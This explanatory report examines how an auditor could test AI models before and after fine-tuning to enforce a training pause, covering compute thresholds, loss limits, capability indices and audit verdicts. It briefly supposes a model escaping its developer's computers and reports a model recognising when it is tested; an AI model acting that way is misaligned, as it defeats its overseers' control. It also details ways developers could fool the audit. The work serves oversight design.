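# Testing a model's capabilities before and after fine-tuning to check that a training pause is kept

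## Why a training pause leaves fine-tuning to be checked

A pause on frontier AI training is a law, an agreement or a company's own decision to stop building AI models more capable than the best existing ones. It need not stop all training. Developers can still adjust their existing models to close a security hole, teach a model to refuse a new kind of dangerous request, or fit it to a particular customer's work. Each adjustment involves more training, which can also make the model more capable, whether or not anyone intended it. One way to check is to test the model before and after each adjustment and compare the results. No developer, regulator or research group appears to have published a complete working scheme for such an audit, but parts of one exist, some as proposals and others as methods that researchers have tried on real models.

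### Two stages of training

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps so that the model's output scores better on some measure. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but is a poor assistant. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure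 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In everyday use "fine-tuning" often covers both, and the distinction matters little for a pause because both start from an existing model and end with a changed one.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A pause would aim to keep the first two abilities from improving, while improvement in the other three qualities would be welcome. But all of these changes come from the same stage of training, sometimes from the same run, and the developer's name for a run doesn't establish which of them it produced.

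A training pause is an attempt to keep the frontier, the level of ability that the best models have reached, where it was when the pause began. Checking whether fine-tuning has raised it requires measuring the models' ability, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### What pauses leave open

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, draft a limit on the computing power that AI companies spend on improving their models. They exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development from the limit. They concede that it would be easier to judge a rule that counted everything a company does as capability work and restricted all of it. They still prefer the narrower rule because it lets companies put their remaining computing power into safety, and because outside access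 to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

Security is a more pressing reason to allow post-training. If users found a prompt that bypassed a released model's refusals and produced working attack code, a developer under a ban on all post-training could filter the model's traffic or withdraw the model, but could not fix the model itself.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 left some training running. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed down because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own risk framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning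 on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The pause applied to post-training itself, and whether a run continued seems to have depended largely on its size. Size is a sensible first guide, but it doesn't measure how the smaller runs changed the models.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Delaying pretraining does not by itself affect the post-training of existing models.

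The most explicit allowance for post-training is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The draft's limits, given in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, are counted in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires a declaration, advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Models that predate the agreement may stay in use, whatever their size, and their owners may post-train them with up to 10^23 operations. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, about 40 times the post-training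 allowance. It also estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, so they would use up the allowance in about 73 days.

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but it counts operations because a regulator can do so in advance, whereas a model's capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain them. It concedes that how post-training computing affects performance is poorly understood. That uncertainty matters more for the post-training allowance than for the rest of the draft. The 10^24 limit is meant to keep new models well below today's best, which leaves some margin for error. An existing frontier model has no such margin, because any general gain would take it beyond today's best. The same 10^23 operations would also produce larger gains each year if training methods kept improving. MIRI cites an estimate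 that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and its draft would restrict research and keep newly invented algorithms out of monitored runs.

MIRI might still tolerate a modest gain from post-training, since its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, not to keep capabilities exactly where they are. The same gain would breach a pause that promises not to advance the frontier, and counting operations would not reveal it.

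### A limit on pretraining loss

Instead of counting operations, a pause can limit some measured property of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026: pretraining loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e raised to the power of the loss if the logarithms are natural ones. A loss of 0.904 then corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing at each step between two and a half equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the figures for 13 models going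 back to GPT-3.5, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, recount, and measured them on code of its own that it had kept out of training.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss is measured at the end of pretraining and later training does not change that measurement, so a limit on loss alone does not restrict post-training. Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining as one of four difficulties, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Pachocki also writes of limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which could include measurements that cover post-training.

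Kaplan replied on 4 December with figures on how much a loss limit would miss. The figures pair OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports them as follows.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
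| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) give the same four scores. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028, fourteen times as much, but the score rose by only 10 points. A limit between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5, at 0.89 for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A 22-point gain is large on this index, where, by 机器之心's figures, 6.9 points separate Anthropic's best released model from the stronger one it was using internally in November 2026.

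These numbers are limited evidence that post-training alone can move the frontier, because they don't come from testing one model before and after. Nearly equal losses on OpenAI's code suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were built from the same pretrained model or very similar ones, but models that match on that code could still differ on other text. Some of the gain also comes from the long reasoning itself, which uses extra computing each time the model answers. This makes post-training's contribution harder to measure but does little to weaken the argument, because reinforcement learning taught the models to use the extra computing well. 机器之心 adds that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as the public gets them. That makes comparisons between the two companies unreliable but should have little effect on a comparison of the four OpenAI models. Anthropic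 was also using an index it had made itself to argue against a rival's proposal.

However, other evidence also suggests that much of the recent progress came from post-training. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the graph has weaknesses, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and the body of held-out code is small. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's public capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup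 began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. This timing is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect if post-training were producing much of the progress.

A pause on pretraining would still slow progress significantly, and probably by a good deal more now than in 2024. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, some seven times faster. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but the later figures have made that part of the argument out of date. Caputo also argued that laws that treat larger pretraining runs as the path to greater capability will miss gains made in other ways, and that argument has held up better.

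It is unclear how far post-training could go if pretraining stopped. Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn developers' existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then most likely build still stronger ones despite a cap on loss. This is their judgement rather than a research result, and they would still welcome the cap as a standard to build on. They also see a small advantage in leaving post-training free, because less unused progress would build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends.

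Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because heavy optimisation magnifies any flaw in how a task rewards the model. The supporting evidence reported by 机器之心 is thin so far. Among four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, but the largest also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested. The argument about incentives does not depend on those scores. If a pause stops developers from improving their products through pretraining but not through post-training, they will put more effort into post-training, and the amount that has to be checked will grow while the pause lasts.

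### The audit and its two errors

The audit begins before a fine-tuning run, when the developer declares the run to an auditor, who tests the current model as a baseline. After the run, the auditor repeats the tests on the new model under the same conditions. The capability change is the second score minus the first. If it is within a gain limit that the rules set in advance, the run passes and the developer may use the new model. Otherwise, the developer must set the model aside. For example, if OpenAI had declared o1 as a run starting from GPT-4o, the capability change on Anthropic's index would have been 15.5 points, even though pretraining loss would not have changed. MIRI's objection to capability limits still applies, because the second test comes after training, so the audit can stop a developer from using a stronger model but not from creating it.

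Comparing test scores from before and after fine-tuning can lead the auditor to pass a run that advanced the frontier, either because the tests did not cover the ability that improved or because the fine-tuned model scored below what it can do. The auditor may also stop a run that did not advance the frontier, because the second score can rise by chance or through a change that has little to do with ability. For example, a model that has only learned to give its answers in the form the grader expects will score higher without being more capable.

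Wrongly passing a fine-tuning run puts a more capable model into use during a pause that was supposed to prevent it, and competitors who learn of it have less reason to keep the pause themselves. Wrongly stopping a run deprives the developer of a product improvement or the public of a security repair. Westover and Sheffield face a similar choice in classifying a company's activities, and they firmly prefer counting harmless work as capability work to letting real capability work through. That preference does fairly little harm in their setting, because a misclassified activity only uses up part of a computing budget. In an audit that decides run by run, the same mistake blocks the run altogether, and if the run was a repair, the flawed model stays in service or its users lose it.

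With a given set of tests, an auditor who sets a lower limit on capability gains will catch more real advances but also block more harmless runs. Reducing both missed advances and wrongly blocked runs requires better measurement, through more test questions, repeated trials and more effort to bring out what each version of the model can do.

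## The steps of an audit, from declared run to verdict

After the developer declares a run and before the first test, the auditor needs to choose the tests and set the rule for judging them. The sequence of steps given here is an illustration, though some of the steps come from published proposals. For instance, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper on verifying AI agreements includes certified model evaluations among three goals, along with tracking chips and checking that nobody uses them for large-scale training.

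In a hypothetical example, a developer under a pause wants to fine-tune its best model for medical coding, which means assigning standard diagnosis and billing codes to doctors' notes. The auditor has a test of 500 questions on general abilities such as mathematics, science and writing software. The gain limit is 3 percentage points, or 15 more correct answers. The limit applies only to this test, so the developer may improve the model's medical coding as much as it can.

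### Declaring the run and fixing the rules

The developer first tells the auditor the run's starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), purpose, data and training method, and how much computing it expects to need. In the example, the data are 50,000 records of about 2,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. If the model has 200 billion weights and sees each record once, the run needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

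Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a country must submit the training code and an estimate of the operations before it begins a run above 10^22 operations. It must also give officials of a new international body supervised access to all the data, and the officials may refuse the run if they cannot see enough. Safeguards against copying and disclosure cover personal health information, which would matter for doctors' notes. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing.

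None of this would apply to the medical-coding run, which needs about one-eightieth of MIRI's threshold of 10^22 operations, or roughly two hours on sixteen H100 chips. The threshold makes sense for new models, because models trained from scratch with 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless. A frontier model doesn't have that margin of safety, so an audit of its fine-tuning would need a much lower threshold, or perhaps no threshold at all.

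The auditor would then have many more declarations to handle, some of them urgent. MIRI's *Article IV*, another version of the draft, treats a run as approved if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend the period. Thirty days is a long time to leave a security hole open. Both versions allow approval to be presumed for some activities, such as safety evaluations and medical technology. An audit could treat security repairs the same way, as long as the tests after the run still took place.

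A truthful declaration can still mislead the auditor about the run. The medical records might include explanations written by a stronger model that could teach the fine-tuned model to reason better about other subjects. They might also contain some of the auditor's test questions, which would raise the score without any gain in ability. The auditor can search the data for copies of the questions, but no team of inspectors could read 100 million tokens closely.

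The auditor uses the declaration to write a test plan. It lists the questions, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the computing time for each answer, the gain limit, the rule for reaching a verdict and the number of retests. The auditor has to settle all this before anyone sees a score. Otherwise the developer could argue for the tests that showed the smallest gain, and a distrustful auditor could pick those that showed the largest. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a similar advantage in European rules under which companies decide in advance which capability levels are unacceptable, rather than using their discretion around the time of release.

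The developer should know the audit's rules but not the test questions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends including private benchmarks in any official measure of capability, because companies may try to game a public one. The auditor should also avoid choosing only tests that match the run's declared purpose. If the declared purpose is medical, for example, a test of medical knowledge might show nothing unusual even though the model has become much better at finding software vulnerabilities.

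### Testing, training and testing again

The auditor now tests the starting checkpoint. In the example it answers 310 of the 500 questions correctly, a score of 62%.

In most safety tests, a developer with something to hide wants the model to score low. This audit measures only the change in score, so such a developer wants a high score before fine-tuning and a low score after it. Suppose the model in service scores 62% and the fine-tuned version scores 67%, a gain of 5 points. If the developer instead submits a secretly improved model that scores 65% as the baseline, the measured gain is only 2 points, which is within the limit. The auditor can guard against this by insisting that the baseline be the version customers already use and by checking its score against earlier results. A baseline can also be accidentally too low, for example if a software tool crashes during the first test, and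 a harmless run may then seem to have produced a large gain.

The developer then carries out the run and hands over the final weights, the training logs and any intermediate checkpoints the auditor requested. The developer could depart from its declaration by adding data, training for longer or using a different method. Some departures are innocent, since engineers often adjust settings when training becomes unstable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that officials approve a set of small changes in advance and that the developer report any it makes.

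A developer could also follow the declaration exactly but train twenty versions of the model, submit the weakest for testing and deploy the strongest. To prevent this, the auditor needs a record of every version and a way to match the tested weights to the deployed ones, such as a digital fingerprint.

After the run, the auditor gives the new model the same 500 questions with the same prompts, tools and computing time. Retesting the saved baseline on the same day helps, because an update to the testing software, or to a model that grades the answers, could otherwise change the new model's score but not the baseline's. In the example, the baseline again scores 62% and the new model gets 319 answers right, or 63.8%, so the capability change is 1.8 points.

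Identical conditions make the scores comparable, but a set-up that suits the old model may not bring out the full ability of the new one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's full ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists prompts, tools, extra computing time and further fine-tuning among the examples of such methods. An auditor could run both comparisons, one with identical conditions and one with the best set-up found for each version. The test plan would have to specify which comparison decides the verdict. Using the larger gain would be cautious but would also stop more harmless runs.

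### The verdict and what follows it

A measured gain of 1.8 points is below the limit of 3, but that is not enough to pass the run. Chance affects which questions a model gets right, so the true gain may be larger or smaller than the measured one. If chance could plausibly account for 3 points in either direction, the true gain could be anywhere from −1.2 to 4.8 points, and the auditor cannot tell whether the developer has kept to the limit. Under a cautious rule, the auditor passes a run only if the results exclude a gain above the limit. With the same allowance for chance, the verdicts would be as follows.

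| Measured gain (points) | Plausible true gain | Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 to 2 | Pass | The developer may use the new weights |
| 1.8 | −1.2 to 4.8 | Inconclusive | The weights stay locked while the auditor gathers more data |
| 7 | 4 to 10 | Fail | The developer deletes, quarantines or restricts the new weights |
| Any, from a faulty test | Unknown | Retest | The auditor discards the result and repeats the test |

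The auditor should retest when a measurement went wrong, for example because the developer supplied the wrong checkpoint or the training data contained some of the test questions. If the measurement was valid but inconclusive, the auditor should add new data to the old rather than start again, because repeated attempts make a wrongful pass more likely. If a run that slightly exceeds the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, three independent attempts give it a 14% chance of passing at least once.

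Some results will stay inconclusive however long the auditor keeps testing, so the rules must specify whether doubt counts against the developer. The auditor could fail the medical-coding model if doubt remains. For a security repair, there is a case for releasing the repaired version under restrictions while testing continues. That exception would give developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs, so the auditor would have to check that the flaw was real.

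When a run fails the audit, deleting the model is the most complete remedy, but it is hard to prove that the developer has deleted every copy. Deletion also destroys the evidence that either side would need in an appeal. The developer still has the data and training code, so it could recreate the medical-coding model in about two hours.

Under quarantine, the weights go into encrypted storage that neither the developer nor the auditor can open alone. This preserves the evidence and lets the developer use the model later if the limits rise. But the weights could still be stolen, and a developer that expects the pause to end soon has some reason to stockpile quarantined models.

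Restricted use would let hospitals send records to the new model through a service that blocks all other requests. The public would benefit from the run, but users might find ways around the filter, and the developer's own staff would still have access to a more capable model. The staff's access is a serious weakness if the pause is meant to stop AI from speeding up AI research. The European Commission's code includes comparable measures for models with unacceptable risks. The company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before it proceeds.

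### When the test comes too late

The audit does not answer MIRI's objection that a verdict after training may come too late. A developer could also exceed a capability limit without knowing, whereas it is unlikely to exceed a computing limit by accident. The AI Futures Project agrees that after-the-fact evaluation does not work when a single failure is irreversible, and it wants assessors to estimate the risk of a company's future operations instead.

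How much this matters depends on what the run produces. If the medical-coding model were 5 points stronger than the old one, the developer could lock the weights away and little harm would follow. But if a run produced a model that could break out of the developer's computers, a verdict the following week might be useless. The disagreement is about whether one fine-tuning run can turn a model that is safe to keep into one that isn't. Four safeguards might make that less likely or catch it sooner.

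An auditor could test checkpoints during the run. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials may request checkpoints at any time and order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. If ability rose steadily and the auditor tested the model after each tenth of the run, at most a tenth of the total gain would go unnoticed between tests. But ability may rise unevenly, and quick tests are less precise than full ones. Training would also have to stop during each test, because the two-hour medical-coding run could otherwise finish before anyone had scored the first checkpoint.

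Small trial runs could give a warning before the main run starts. The developer might first train on a tenth of the records and use the result to predict the effect of the rest. Developers already make such forecasts for pretraining, but MIRI points out two weaknesses. The forecasts predict loss, which is hard to translate into real abilities, and they assume that training methods and data quality stay the same. MIRI allows that solid predictions might become possible if a halt had stopped progress on both. A trial on the same model with the same kind of data should be a better guide than a forecast from a small model to a large one. However, the trial creates another model that the auditor has to test, and it cannot rule out an ability that appears only with more training.

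A computing ceiling works without any test of the model, so it is a useful backstop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that combines strict oversight above a computing threshold with audits of the models themselves. MIRI's general allowance of 10^23 operations is more than 800 times what the medical-coding run needs, so the ceiling for a single run could be much tighter. For example, the auditor could cap that run at twice its declared computing.

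A computing ceiling protects less well if someone finds a more efficient way to train. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, or around two years of ordinary progress. MIRI worries that a similar advance in fine-tuning could arrive with little warning. An audit with such a ceiling would therefore probably need its own list of approved techniques.

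The last safeguard is that most fine-tuning runs are small. A developer that fine-tunes a model already knows a good deal about how it behaves, and two hours of training on medical records will probably not change it very much. This is a good argument for the typical run, but the long reinforcement-learning runs that probably produced o1 and o3 show that post-training can also make large changes. MIRI also thinks that today's frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, in which case even a small change could be too much.

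Some dangers would remain even with all four safeguards. Thieves could steal the new weights before the audit is finished. A model could cause harm during training, particularly in reinforcement learning that lets it run software or use the internet. The developer would also learn from a failed run which data and methods raise ability, and deleting the weights would not remove that knowledge. The auditor could reduce the first two risks by quarantining every new checkpoint until it passes, with no internet connection and no use inside the company. For the medical-coding run, these precautions and a tight ceiling seem a reasonable answer to MIRI's objection. They would not be enough for a long reinforcement-learning run on a model close to a dangerous threshold, so a pause should prohibit such runs in advance.

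### A favourable rating and its basis

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) presents a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. One of them is capability-evaluation reporting, in which a tester records which model took which test and the result. Ansari rates each mechanism against four kinds of adversary with low, medium or high resources, where high means roughly those of a state. Evaluation reporting is the only mechanism rated "adequate" against fine-tuners at every resource level. Its ratings against developers and deployers (the organisations that run a model for users) are lower.

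| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Developer | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Deployer | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |

The good rating rests on the argument that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can defeat any control that depends on the model's own behaviour, but a new evaluation would still show that its capabilities had diverged from the baseline. Ansari did not test how large the divergence must be for an evaluation to reveal it, and describes the rating as a best case. An adversary with enough resources could decline to run the evaluation, submit a different model, alter the reporting software or disclose only the convenient results. Ansari assigned all the adversary ratings alone. A second rater checked how ready seven of the twenty mechanisms were for use, but evaluation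 reporting was not among them.

The ratings against developers are more relevant to a pause, because the company doing the fine-tuning also built the model and controls the tests and records. A frontier company has at least medium resources, so the appropriate rating is "partial" at best. However, Ansari was rating reports that are only as reliable as the company that writes them. An outside auditor who chose the questions and ran the tests would remove several of the weaknesses, but the company could still submit a different model. Ansari suggests rating independent or cryptographically secured evaluation separately in future. None of the commercial evaluation services in the study signs its results cryptographically, and Ansari judges that doing so still requires research and development.

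The taxonomy thus supports comparing a model with its baseline, but it is not evidence that an audit would catch a determined developer. Ansari treats evaluation reporting as a primary tool only in agreements between countries, where a shared certification authority could vouch for the results.

### Existing duties to re-test a changed model

The EU's July 2025 code already requires companies to reassess some fine-tuned models. A company must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds. One example the European Commission gives is a material change in capabilities through "further post-training". If the company made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must finish a full risk assessment before release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the duty as applying before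 "a significant update" of an existing model. Companies must also run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they may define by time, the amount of computing used in training, or stage of development.

Several parts of the code resemble the steps of an audit. The safety report must outline the techniques that the company plans to use on the model over the next six months, which is a rough form of declaration. It must also explain how test scores compare across versions of the model. For its most capable models on the market, a company must update the report at least every six months, unless their capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have stayed the same or another exception applies.

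The code differs from a pause audit mainly in what the tests have to show. Under the code, a company has to show that a model's risks are acceptable, usually by reference to capability tiers it has defined in advance, but not that the model has stayed the same. If the medical-coding run raised general ability by 8 points but left the model in the same tier, the company could judge the risks acceptable and release the model, even though the run would fail the audit. A run that weakened the model's refusals without making it more capable could pass the audit and still require a new assessment under the code.

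The company also decides whether a change is material, and may need to test the model to find out. The lighter tests help with this but need not meet the code's full evaluation standards. Outside evaluators take part in some assessments, and the EU's AI Office receives the reports. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the EU's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. These powers strengthen the duty to assess risks, but that duty still does not limit capability gains.

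How often a signatory re-tests a model depends largely on its own safety framework, where it must describe and justify its trigger points. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between April and September 2025. Companies write these frameworks and can revise them, so a signatory could change its trigger points during a pause unless the pause agreement sets them. Under the code, a signatory must log its revisions and give the AI Office each new version within five business days of confirming it.

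## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

In the medical-coding example, the verdict depended on one test of 500 questions and a gain limit of 3 percentage points. An auditor would have to defend both choices. A test of mathematics, science and software covers only some of the abilities that matter in a pause, and 3 points can mean a small gain on one test and a large gain on another.

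### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to express a model's general ability as one number. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

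The method gives each AI model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as models pass that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

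| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has a capability of 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or about 150, and a score of 59% on WeirdML gives the same result. If someone publishes a harder benchmark, on which a model at 140 scores 12% and a model at 150 scores 27%, those two scores imply a slope of about 0.1 and a difficulty of about 160. A third model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 160, even if it was never tested on WeirdML or ARC-AGI. Models tested on several benchmarks link all the benchmarks to one scale.

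Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points per year. At that pace, a one-point limit on gains would allow about 26 days of ordinary progress.

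Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. In an audit, results from other companies' models could therefore change the verdict, so the auditor would have to freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes when the pause began.

Anthropic's index uses the same method with different data. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published tests. Few models and benchmarks appear in both Anthropic's data and Epoch's, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that model's tests, Anthropic revised the wording to distinguish the two indices.

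The choice of index could decide whether a run passes an audit. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index and 142.7 on Epoch's, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147.1 on Epoch's. If OpenAI had declared o3 as a run starting from o1, the gain would have been 6.5 points on Anthropic's index and 4.4 on Epoch's. With a limit of 5 points, and ignoring the error margins, the run would have failed on Anthropic's index and passed on Epoch's. Internal benchmarks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't inspect them, and a developer shouldn't supply the index used to judge its own runs.

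### Task length, dangerous fields and loss

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

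Long tasks test planning and recovery from mistakes, which short questions can miss. The time horizon is also easy to explain to a government that has to enforce a pause. Epoch AI notes that when it launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the two measures probably reflect much of the same progress. But a time horizon based on software tasks gives little evidence of whether fine-tuning has taught a model more virology.

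Tests in dangerous fields measure such skills directly. In biology, testers can measure how much a model helps a novice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate an attack's core steps, some with a model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another unofficial summary, reports a virology trial in which protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor could compare a model before and after fine-tuning in the same way. However, recruiting new volunteers for every declared run would be slow and expensive, so such trials make more sense for large runs or for runs where cheaper tests have already given cause for concern.

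Cybersecurity is easier to test automatically. Epoch AI built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To test AI research ability, testers can give a model tasks such as making training code run faster. Anthropic also monitors whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling. This measure is closer to what a pause is meant to prevent, but the company can see the effect only after its staff have used a model for some time. An auditor deciding whether to release new weights needs an answer before then.

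Loss on held-out text is by far the easiest of these measures to compute. An auditor could quickly calculate it for both versions of a model, without writing questions or grading answers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new capabilities as loss continues to fall, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. Because loss isn't tied to a particular skill, it might register such progress when tests for a list of known dangers would not.

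Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their losses per token look lower. This is a problem for setting a common limit across companies, but not for an audit that compares two versions of one model with the same tokenizer.

A more serious problem is that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, a distinction Raschka (2026) also draws in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Fine-tuning can make a model better at solving problems but worse at predicting ordinary text. Loss is also easy to raise deliberately. In a comment on Davidmanheim's article, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could do this while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be simple, but still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

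Loss is therefore a poor basis for passing a run, but it could give a useful warning. If a supposedly small medical fine-tuning run lowered the model's loss on many unrelated kinds of text, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the developer had resumed pretraining and called it fine-tuning.

### Skills that an average hides

A combined score can stay flat while one ability rises sharply. Suppose 50 of the auditor's 500 questions are about finding software vulnerabilities. Before the medical-coding run, the model correctly answers 20 of these and 290 of the other 450, for a total of 310. After the run, it correctly answers 40 of the security questions and 265 of the others, for a total of 305.

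| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities (50) | 20 | 40 | +40 points |
| Everything else (450) | 290 | 265 | −5.6 points |
| Whole test (500) | 310 | 305 | −1 point |

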